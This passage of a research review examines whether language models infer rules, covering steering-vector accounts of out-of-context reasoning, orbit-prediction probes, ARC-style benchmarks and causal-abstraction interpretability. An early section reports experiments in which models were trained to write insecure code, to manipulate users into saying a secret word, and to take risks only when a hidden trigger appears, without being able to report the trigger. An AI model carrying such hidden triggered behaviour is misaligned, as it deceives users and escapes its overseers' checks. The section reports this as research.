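Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that much of this behaviour has a simple explanation. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with a common method called LoRA. It leaves the original weights W unchanged and learns a small correction:

output = Wx + cBAx

where x is the input to one part of the network, A and B are small trained matrices, and c is a constant. The correction BAx is a vector, and in this experiment it could point in many different directions depending on x.

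In practice, LoRA's correction hardly changed direction from token to token. The researchers compared the corrections for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and nearly all of them lay along the same line. Fine-tuning had in effect added one fixed direction to the network's activity. They then trained a single vector, known as a steering vector, and added it directly instead of using LoRA. For hidden cities and functions, they added it only at the codename, and the models could then name the city or describe the function at least as well as after LoRA.

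Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as Tokyo or caution and uses them in many kinds of answer. A vector that pushes the model towards one of these concepts improves its answers to the training questions and changes its answers to related ones. In a model trained to make safe choices, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and "lowering", but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

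In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same for models trained to write insecure code and for models trained to get a user to say a secret word. The table shows the share of answers in which the models correctly described their trained behaviour.

| What the researchers trained | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
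|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Smallest possible LoRA in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated, and the vector for one had little effect on the other. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a general capacity for self-knowledge. A vector that pushes a model towards the concept of insecurity might make it both write insecure code and answer "insecure" when asked about its code, without the model examining its own behaviour. Asking the model about someone else's code would help to test this.

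If this explanation is right, some inference still takes place. No single pair of numbers identifies the function 3x + 2, so training has to combine many pairs to find a vector that works. But the vector only has to select a procedure, and the original model could already multiply and add. The task vectors in Gibson and colleagues' Markov chain experiments worked in much the same way, selecting which stored table a later layer used. The fine-tuned model has inferred which familiar rule applies, but that gives no reason to expect that it could learn a procedure it couldn't already carry out.

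The explanation also has gaps. If training found the model's existing direction for London, the learned vector should resemble the difference between the network's activity for "London" and for the codename. Wang and colleagues found little resemblance for functions or cities, and repeated training runs produced different vectors. When they applied LoRA to all layers instead of one, Gemma almost completely failed to name the cities or describe the functions. Their result shows one way a model can do this, but it does not establish that GPT-3.5 did it the same way.

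A fixed vector can also have effects that depend on the input. The researchers trained one to make Gemma take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They added the same vector every time, and the model still behaved correctly with and without the trigger. However, neither this vector nor LoRA let the model report that it had a trigger.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Language models are trained on text that already covers Paris and addition. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a transformer from scratch on only the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

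Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that also applies to other problems. To find out whether the network had made a similar step, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive-bias probe, which tests how a network extrapolates from a small amount of new data:

1. Choose the quantities that the proposed rule depends on, called the state. For Newton's laws, these are the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
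2. Make a small dataset in which the answers depend only on the state, fine-tune a copy of the network on it, and record the copy's predictions for new inputs.
3. Repeat this with many datasets. Vafa and colleagues used 100, with 100 examples each.
4. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions, and compare the results with those of a reference learner that receives the state directly.

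The probe tests whether the state determines the network's predictions. It doesn't score individual predictions as right or wrong, because many functions of the state can fit a small dataset. The orbit network failed this test because it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives it as:

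F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A computer then searched for a formula that matched the network's predictions. It did this for five samples of test cases and found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance at all. The reference learner based each prediction on the two training cases with the most similar states, and the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. Passing the test therefore doesn't require knowing the law, only comparing cases by the right quantities.

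Vafa and colleagues took all five samples from the same fine-tuned network, which computes one function throughout, although they say it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The different formulas show that no simple law fits the network's predictions, and some of the differences between them could come from an unstable search.

The results were similar for the board game Othello. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. The researchers then gave each board position a random label and fine-tuned the transformer on 100 examples. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board and should then get the same label. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and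 0.84.

The trained network was especially likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. It had originally been trained only to produce legal moves, which did little to teach it to tell such boards apart. But what it had learned about the game still helped when the researchers fine-tuned it to say which player had more pieces. It was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for the untrained network.

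### Kepler's rule or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed partly because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. The network had to learn from the data which bins are close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up.

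They then varied how many past positions the network had access to, and measured how accurately they could read physical quantities from its internal activity. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Past positions visible | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A formula for short time steps helps to explain the difference:

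next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

With two positions, the network has everything on the right-hand side except the acceleration, which is proportional to the force, so it has to compute something close to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it, which also gave more accurate predictions.

This changes what the failure of the original network might mean. Kepler's ellipse is a correct general rule for the path of a single planet around a sun, so good predictions of such paths can't show whether a network uses Kepler's rule or Newton's. The two rules differ in what else they can be used for, and the inductive-bias probe tests that difference.

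Liu and colleagues did not run that probe on their networks. Being able to read the force from a network's activity doesn't show that the network would use it in a new task. Their problem was also easier, because every orbit had the same sun and the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass.

### Learning in weights and learning in context

The same examples can go into a model's training data or its input, and researchers have compared what models learn from each. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) uses a test that separates two ways of generalising. Suppose a learner sees that red squares and red circles belong to group 1 and blue circles to group 2, and must then classify a blue square. Rule-based generalisation applies the simplest rule that fits the examples, which is that colour determines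 the group, and so puts the blue square in group 2. Exemplar-based generalisation compares the new case with the old ones on every feature. The blue square shares its shape with the red squares and its colour with the blue circles, so the two groups are equally likely.

Small transformers trained on artificial data of this kind always followed the rule when they had learned the examples during training, but relied on similarity to the examples when these were in the input. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule even when the examples were in the input, while one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on similarity. Training a small transformer on sequences that required a rule also made it follow rules when the examples were in the input. Chan and colleagues suggest that language, which is full of rules, has the same effect on large models.

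More recent work has found cases in which language models generalise better from context than from fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information each way. In one test, the model was given descriptions of fictional celebrities with the name always first, then had to choose the name that matched a description. Its accuracy was almost perfect with the training set in its input but near zero after fine-tuning. In preliminary experiments with an invented procedure similar to calculus, learning in context also worked better on new combinations of the procedure's rules.

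These results seem to conflict with those of Treutlein and colleagues, whose models learned more from fine-tuning than from examples in context. This may be partly because GPT-3.5 was worse at using long inputs and was given at most 200 examples in context but thousands in training. Another possible reason, if the single-direction explanation is right, is that fine-tuning can link "City 50337" to everything a model has already learned about Paris, but the model has no existing concept of a fictional celebrity to link to.

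Fine-tuning also works better when the training data include some of the inferences. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model read the training documents in context and write out reversed statements and other conclusions. After fine-tuning on both the documents and these conclusions, Gemini often did at least as well as it had with the documents in context. But a model had already drawn many of the inferences before fine-tuning began.

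Neither fine-tuning nor in-context learning has a clear advantage on unfamiliar rules. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters, using artificial languages generated by grammars. A model passed the test if it gave valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones, including invalid strings that were only a small edit away from a valid one. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the language used in training. On other languages the two methods did equally well, but they succeeded only when the new language was close to the original. The results of in-context learning also depended on which symbols were used to write a language, although changing the symbols leaves the grammar the same.

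## How can behaviour show whether a model has the rule?

A correct answer is weak evidence that a model has the rule, because other rules and shortcuts often give the same answer. Suppose a model either has the rule and is always right, or uses a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. One correct answer multiplies the odds that it has the rule by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Ten correct answers multiply them by about 2.9, if the shortcut's mistakes are independent. But if the shortcut is right only 10% of the time on a particular kind of query, one correct answer to such a query multiplies the odds by 10. A few well-chosen queries can therefore provide more evidence than many ordinary ones, but choosing them requires some idea of which shortcuts the model might use.

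### Why exams work for people

Teachers also judge understanding from a few questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a small number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one haiku is enough to reveal the mistake.

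Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if nobody who misunderstands the concept could answer them all correctly. Suppose the rule is to double a number and add one, and the only mistake pupils make is to triple the number instead. Both methods turn 1 into 3, but the rule turns 2 into 5 while tripling turns it into 6, so asking about 2 is a keystone. That question would not catch a model that had learned the cubic formula from the beginning of this report, which also turns 2 into 5. A keystone for people is only sure to work for a model if the model can misunderstand the concept in the same ways people can. When a model passes the keystone but still misunderstands the concept, they call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

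In one study, researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. But when they had to write or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time. When they had to judge whether an example fitted such a concept, they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

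The argument holds only if a person who can define a concept can also use it, and a student who has memorised a textbook can't always do so. The definition of a haiku may likewise have appeared many times in a model's training data. Puzzles with new rules are a better test, because the model has no definition to recall.

### Six kinds of test

The table shows the main tests, using the rule 2x + 1 and the examples (1, 3), (2, 5) and (4, 9).

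| Test | Example | What success rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New range | Give the output for 100 | A stored table, nearest-neighbour matching and the cubic | Rules that differ only beyond the new range |
| Changed irrelevant features | Write the numbers as words | Patterns that depend on digits | Patterns in the numbers themselves |
| Stating the rule | "Double it and add one" | Never having found the rule | Whether the model uses it to answer |
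| Judging cases | Does (7, 14) fit? | Loose patterns, such as "the output is larger" | Stricter patterns, such as "the output is odd" |
| Repairing wrong cases | Correct the output in (7, 14) | Patterns that reveal an error but not the right answer | Other rules that give 15 |
| Inverting the rule | Which input gives 21? | A table that covers only the inputs already seen | Trying inputs one by one |

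Failure is ambiguous too, since a model that has the rule can still misread the input or make a slip. A model that succeeds on simple cases may fail when they are combined, as did the transformers that solved both parts of a grammar problem but not the whole. Matched control tasks, like those in the tile games, help researchers compare learners but do not test other uses of the rule.

A new range of inputs is a fair test only if the examples give the solver a reason to expect a particular answer there. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) illustrates this with an ARC puzzle in which every grid is 3 × 3 and each row has one grey cell, whose position determines the row's new colour. One program for generating extra cases keeps the grids at 3 × 3, while another makes them wider, splits each row into three regions and uses the region that contains the grey cell. Both programs fit the examples,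 but a solver has little reason to expect the second. When *PotARCin* tested models' solutions to ARC puzzles on these broader kinds of case, accuracy fell to roughly 3%. The low accuracy is weak evidence about whether the models had found the original rules.

### Grading the rules that models state

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to give both an output grid and their rule for each puzzle from ConceptARC, which is simpler than ARC. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts. They compared the results with answers and rules from people in an earlier study.

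The researchers graded the rules by hand. An "intended" rule captures the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind. An "unintended" rule fits the examples but misses the concept, and an "incorrect" rule doesn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom shapes from a stack:

| Solver | Stated rule, in brief | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
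| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Unintended |
| o3 | Remove all the smallest shapes | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid for the query. The rule used the numbers that stand for colours in the text version of the puzzle, although their order has no meaning.

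An unintended rule can also give the right grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule, which happened to give the right answer, was to find the least common colour numbers, sort them and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one.

With puzzles in text form, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73.0% for people. But in runs where the models could also use Python, the researchers judged about 27% of the rules behind o3's and Gemini's correct grids to be unintended or incorrect. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Of the models' rules that fitted the examples, about 30% were unintended. The comparison with people is approximate, because the researchers couldn't classify 19% of the human rules and had none for people's incorrect grids.

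When the models saw the puzzles as images, their grids made them look worse at finding rules than they were. With Python available, the scores were:

| Model | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, so they could find the right rule and still draw the wrong answer.

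Grading involves judgement, but four graders agreed on about 85% of a sample of 192 rules. The models' grids also matched their stated rules more than 90% of the time, which suggests the rules were not just invented explanations. But the rules were less stable than the scores. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, its rule received the same grade every time on only about 55% of them.

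### Does it matter what people intended?

A model that uses an unintended rule is still using a rule, and the examples may support that rule as well as the intended one. In addition, the human participants saw pictures while the models received numbers, and nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would use the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing other researchers' claim that high scores on the text version are evidence of human-like abstraction. Their results are good evidence against that claim, but weaker evidence that the models cannot infer rules at all.

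New cases can show whether a model has the intended rule or a different one that fits the same examples. In one puzzle, shapes overlap and the solver has to identify the one at the bottom. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This works for the examples and all three test grids, because the bottom shape fills the smallest share of its box in each. A new grid in which another shape filled a smaller share would distinguish the two rules.

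Changing the symbols tests for shortcuts that use the digits standing for colours. The researchers replaced the ten digits with punctuation marks, which left every rule about shapes and positions unchanged. GPT-5.2's average accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They concluded that the model had become too dependent on the usual digits. Some of the fall could have come from difficulty reading grids of punctuation, which would affect even a model with the right rule.

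Hand grading is slow, so *A2RBench* (2026) uses a language model to read the solver's reasoning and sort correct answers into "surface fitting", "inferior rule" and "correct generalization". This makes it possible to grade many more answers, but the grader can misclassify an answer if the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the solver reached it.

### Ten queries instead of one

Another approach is to test the same rule with more queries. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a program that generated 1,600 new ConceptARC-style puzzles, each with three examples and ten queries. The best of eight open-weight language models, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of the queries correctly. It got at least one query right on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%.

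If every query had the same independent 63.5% chance of success, the model would have got all ten right on about 1% of the puzzles. Its successes were therefore concentrated on certain puzzles, as expected if it had found some rules and not others. But on about 70% of the puzzles, it got some queries right and others wrong. In these cases, it may have had a partial rule, or had the right rule but struggled to apply it.

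The puzzles are unlikely to be the main problem. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand, and on 69% of them, at least one model solved each of the ten queries. But three examples may be too few for some learners. A small network trained from scratch on three examples per puzzle got all ten queries right on 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it did so on 58%, more than any language model did with three.

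### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell adapted the approach of Mancoridis and colleagues to ARC. Their benchmark, PotARCin, tests whether a model that has seen a puzzle's examples can use the rule in five ways:

- **Definition:** write a Python program that carries out the rule.
- **Classification:** judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule, with no mistakes.
- **Generation:** make a new pair that follows the rule.
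- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule without changing it too much.
- **Inversion:** find an input that would produce a given output.

Each request starts a new conversation. Scoring can be automated because each puzzle has two programs, a generator that produces new cases and a verifier that applies the correct rule to any input. Scoring an inversion, for example, means running the verifier on the model's proposed input and checking that it produces the required output. Any input that does so is correct, even if it differs from the generator's. The test of the model's own program is harder and covers the original puzzle, about 250 stored cases and 50 new ones.

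For classification and editing, the researchers needed wrong pairs that looked plausible. They made them in five ways:

| Method | How it makes a wrong pair |
|---|---|
| Mismatch | Combines an input with a similar-looking output from another case of the same puzzle |
| Retrieval | Takes a pair from a different puzzle with a similar rule |
| Human error | Uses a wrong grid that a person produced |
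| Damaged program | Removes part of a correct program and runs what is left |
| Colour flip | Recolours a cell and any connected cells of the same colour |

The verifier then confirms that the pair breaks the rule. Editing uses only the last three methods.

The researchers tested five models twice on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and on P-ARC, 50 new puzzles made by hand. The "if independent" column shows how often each model would pass all five tests on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles if success on one test were unrelated to success on another.

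| Model | ARC-AGI-1: output grid | All five uses | If independent | P-ARC: output grid | All five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

Ranking the models by their output grids alone would be misleading. Gemini and Claude produced almost the same share of correct grids, but Gemini passed all five tests much more often. Kimi scored lowest on grids but passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax.

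The P-ARC scores are lower partly because the puzzles are harder, and perhaps also because the models are less familiar with them. Anthropic reported training Claude Opus 4.6 on the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, and the other developers have probably done the same. The models found wrong grids made by people especially hard to reject, and on P-ARC they accepted between 47% and 71% of these grids as correct. Some of these mistakes come from a similar but wrong reading of the rule, which may also fit the examples.

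### Is passing five tests simply harder than passing one?

A model that passes each of five independent tests 80% of the time will pass all five only 33% of the time, so part of the drop in the table comes simply from requiring the model to pass every test. GPT-5.4 scored 73.6%, 83.8%, 77.2%, 84.0% and 85.1% on the five tests. If they were independent, it would pass all five 34.0% of the time, the product of those scores. If having the rule were all that mattered, the model would pass or fail all five together, and would pass them all about as often as it passed the hardest, 73.6% of the time. The actual figure, 46.6%, is closer to the 34.0% expected from independent tests.

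Every model passed all five tests more often than would be expected if its results on them were independent. This could happen because a model that has the rule can use it in several ways, but it would also happen if some puzzles were easier than others.

The researchers also compared running five different tests once each with running one test five times. They chose 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests, leaving out those with very simple rules. Five different tests revealed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and five repeats of a single test did so in 20.2%. Most of this difference came from the generation test. Without it, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Different tests still give information about different skills, but this experiment is weak evidence that they reveal many more failures than repeating one test does.

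GPT-5.4 was also unreliable on puzzles it had apparently mastered. The researchers gave it ten new versions of the tests for each of the same 20 puzzles, and it failed at least one version for 15 of the puzzles. The programs it had written for these puzzles still passed, even on up to 10,000 more cases. It had written rules that worked very widely but could not use them reliably in other ways.

Nobody knows how often people would pass all five tests. The researchers kept a P-ARC puzzle only if at least one team member other than its author could solve it, but solving it meant producing the output grid, not the five other uses. Many people who understand a rule couldn't write it in Python. Bugs could also explain some of the models' failures on the definition test. About 84% of the failed programs on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles ran but gave a wrong grid, either because the rule was wrong or because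 the code didn't do what the model intended.

### Contradicting a correct rule

The researchers also used the programs to check whether a model's other answers followed the rule it had written. They selected cases where the program solved the original puzzle but the model's answer to another test was wrong. The program's output matched the wrong answer in only 21.1% of these cases on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 17.1% on P-ARC, so in most of them the model had contradicted its own correct rule.

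These percentages sound more damning than they are. A completely correct program would disagree with every wrong answer, so low agreement follows almost automatically from the way the researchers selected the cases. How often the models made mistakes after writing a correct program is more informative. The paper's counts give these error rates, averaged over the five models:

| Test | ARC-AGI-1 | P-ARC |
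|---|---|---|
| Judging a single pair | 7% | 19% |
| Making a new pair | 16% | 40% |
| Inverting the rule | 10% | 30% |

When the models had written a correct rule, they could therefore usually apply it, but not reliably, especially on new puzzles. The P-ARC figures are rough because the models wrote few correct programs for those puzzles.

Each test started a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again and may have found a different one. A contradiction between its answers therefore doesn't show that it had the rule and failed to apply it. In the ConceptARC study, where models gave the rule and the grid in the same answer, the two nearly always matched. Giving the model its own program before asking it to judge or invert cases would help separate a failure to find the rule again from a failure to use it.

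### Finding a rule and applying it

In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) separated finding a rule from applying it by changing the rules of arithmetic. For example, a plus sign might mean multiplication, or the digits of the answer might be reversed. In one version of each problem, the model sees up to 512 solved examples and has to work out what changed. In the other, the researchers also tell the model what changed. A model that succeeds only when told the rule can apply it but has trouble finding it.

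The table compares 512 examples without the rule to the rule without any examples.

| Model | Examples only | Rule only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.3% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The two older models were much better at applying rules than at finding them. GPT-5 did slightly better with examples than with a one-sentence description of the rule, perhaps because the examples settled details that the description left open.

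The averages hide large differences between rules. When Qwen2.5 72B had 512 examples of a rule that reversed digits, it scored 24.9% without being told the rule and 85.3% when told it, so its main difficulty was finding the rule. When the answer had to be in another number base, telling it the base raised its score only from 36.0% to 43.6%, so it had trouble with the calculation itself.

Many of the mistakes came from falling back on ordinary arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by replacing the usual symbols with letters, so that the model had to work out what "5 A 4" meant. It was much easier for the model to learn a new symbol's meaning than to ignore a familiar one's. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 96.4% of the letter problems right, compared with about 29% when familiar symbols had swapped meanings.

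Ordinary arithmetic can also give the right answer by coincidence. Suppose the rule swaps the digits 1 and 2 in both the problem and the answer. Then 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20, which is 233, and swapping the digits again gives 133, the same as the ordinary answer. This happened in about 20% of the problems. Models given no examples or rule scored close to 20% overall, but none scored above 0.4% on the other problems.

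An answer marked wrong can also come from a reasonable rule. The researchers had another language model turn each solver's explanation into a program, then checked whether the program fitted every example and produced the solver's answer. Accepting these answers raised GPT-5's score with a single example by 59 percentage points, but hardly changed the scores with 16 or more examples. Marking answers against one official rule is therefore unfair when there are very few examples, but much less so when there are many. ARC puzzles also have only a few examples, though each grid contains far more information than one line of arithmetic.

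### Reasoning effort and newer models

Most of the models in PotARCin ran with little reasoning because testing five uses of every rule is expensive. This probably lowered their scores. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tests on 37.6% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with its reasoning budget, but on only 21.8% without it. A larger budget might raise its score, but the researchers did not test that.

PotARCin's results do not cover the stronger models that have appeared since. The closest evidence comes from GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize found that when the model had only its own notes, lowering the reasoning effort from maximum to low cut its score from 62.7% to 17.5%. When the model kept its earlier reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics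 for the model after launch, so small differences between the scores may not be meaningful.

To play these games well, a model has to use what it learns in several ways, such as predicting the effect of a move and planning towards a goal. When it could run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to get through a maze with guards. It then added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. This is stronger evidence that it had found the rules than a correct output grid would be, because a wrong rule would often lead to a wrong prediction. But the games don't separately test whether a model can judge, repair or invert individual cases, which is where earlier models often failed.

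## Can the rule be found inside the network?

Two procedures that always give the same answers, such as 2x + 1 and (x + 1)² − x², can compute different values along the way. Researchers can look for those values in a network's activations, but a network may contain a value that it never uses. Researchers therefore also change the value and check whether the network's answer changes as it would in the procedure.

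Suppose a network answers 7 for the input 3 and 21 for the input 10, and a researcher suspects that it computes (x + 1)² − x². To test this, she runs the network on both inputs, then runs it on 3 again, replacing the activations she thinks hold (x + 1)² with those from the run on 10.

| Run | (x + 1)² | x² | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 3 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Input 10 | 121 | 100 | 21 |
| Input 3, with the first square from 10 | 121 | 9 | 112 |

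If she is right, the network will answer 112. No whole-number input normally gives that answer, because 2x + 1 is always odd. A network that doubles its input and adds one has no square to replace, and replacing its doubled number would give 21.

Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to a part of the network, and changing those parts affects the network's output in the same way that changing the variables affects the algorithm's output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the match is rarely perfect in large networks, so researchers measure the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

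*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task with four items, grouped into two pairs. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In a small hand-built network, two units compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to zero, so both units are zero only if the first pair matches. For the input (5, 5, 2, 7), the answer is "no". Copying in the values of those two units from a run on (1, 4, 3, 3), where the first pair doesn't match, should change the answer to "yes", because the network now treats both pairs as mismatched.

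Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. If one neuron holds u + v and another holds u − v, neither holds u, but half their sum equals u. Researchers therefore use an alignment map to convert the activations into new coordinates, make the swap there, and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted answer. In a network trained on the matching task, Geiger and other colleagues found no groups of neurons that corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but they found the variables after rotating the activations.

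### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because almost any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves it. The proof assumes that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that each possible answer can be produced by some activations in each layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Roughly, the map can then identify the inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and supply activations that produce that answer.

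The researchers also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. In the proposed algorithm, a variable records the order of the names. With a complicated map, every swap gave the predicted answer, even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, which include rotations, the share of successful swaps rose during training, roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

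But the complicated map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers should check whether a map works on new inputs.

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is useless. They argue that even a contrived map shows how to control the network, which they are willing to call implementation in a minimal sense, but that a good explanation must also predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, someone who uses the matching algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and faces should also be able to compare arrows, provided they can tell up from down. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. This defence of the method is convincing, but it means accepting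 that successful swaps on familiar inputs prove little on their own.

Restricting researchers to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model stores the carry as a variable, copying its value from the second sum to the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations did not find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map seemed to.

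The researchers then examined what this map was using. One direction in the model's activity separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and another shifted the answer up or down by ten. The map had linked the two, so a difference along the first shifted the model's activity along the second. Removing both directions cut the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely relied on them for addition. Other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal, but the same kind of map also made the gender of a sentence's subject seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural, even though English has no such rule.

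### Addition on a circle

The best-understood case of a rule inside a network is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on such sums and worked out the algorithm they had learned. For numbers a and b and a clock with p hours, it has three steps:

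1. Turn each number into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a. Here w = 2πk/p, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. Combine the two points using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

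On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, the number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1, and its neighbour 2 gets cos 30°, or 0.87. On a 113-hour clock, still with k = 1, the neighbour would get 0.998, too close to 1 for a clear choice. With k = 40, the neighbour gets −0.61. The network adds the scores from several frequencies, so the correct answer's total is clearly the highest.

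Nanda and colleagues tested this account by examining the network's weights and activations and by removing parts of the computation at particular frequencies. This evidence matters because a clock with 113 hours has only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, few enough for a network to store every answer in a table.

The networks first memorised their training sums. The circular algorithm then developed gradually, but accuracy on new sums stayed low. In the last phase, the networks lost their memorised answers and accuracy on new sums rose sharply, a delayed jump known as grokking. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised solution was noise that hid the general one. Tests of the networks' answers would therefore have missed the rule while it was forming.

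Later work found that similar networks can average the two points instead of adding their angles, a variant known as the pizza algorithm. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at half the total angle, but its distance from the centre depends on a − b. If the points are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is the centre, which gives no information about the sum, so the network has to rely on other frequencies.

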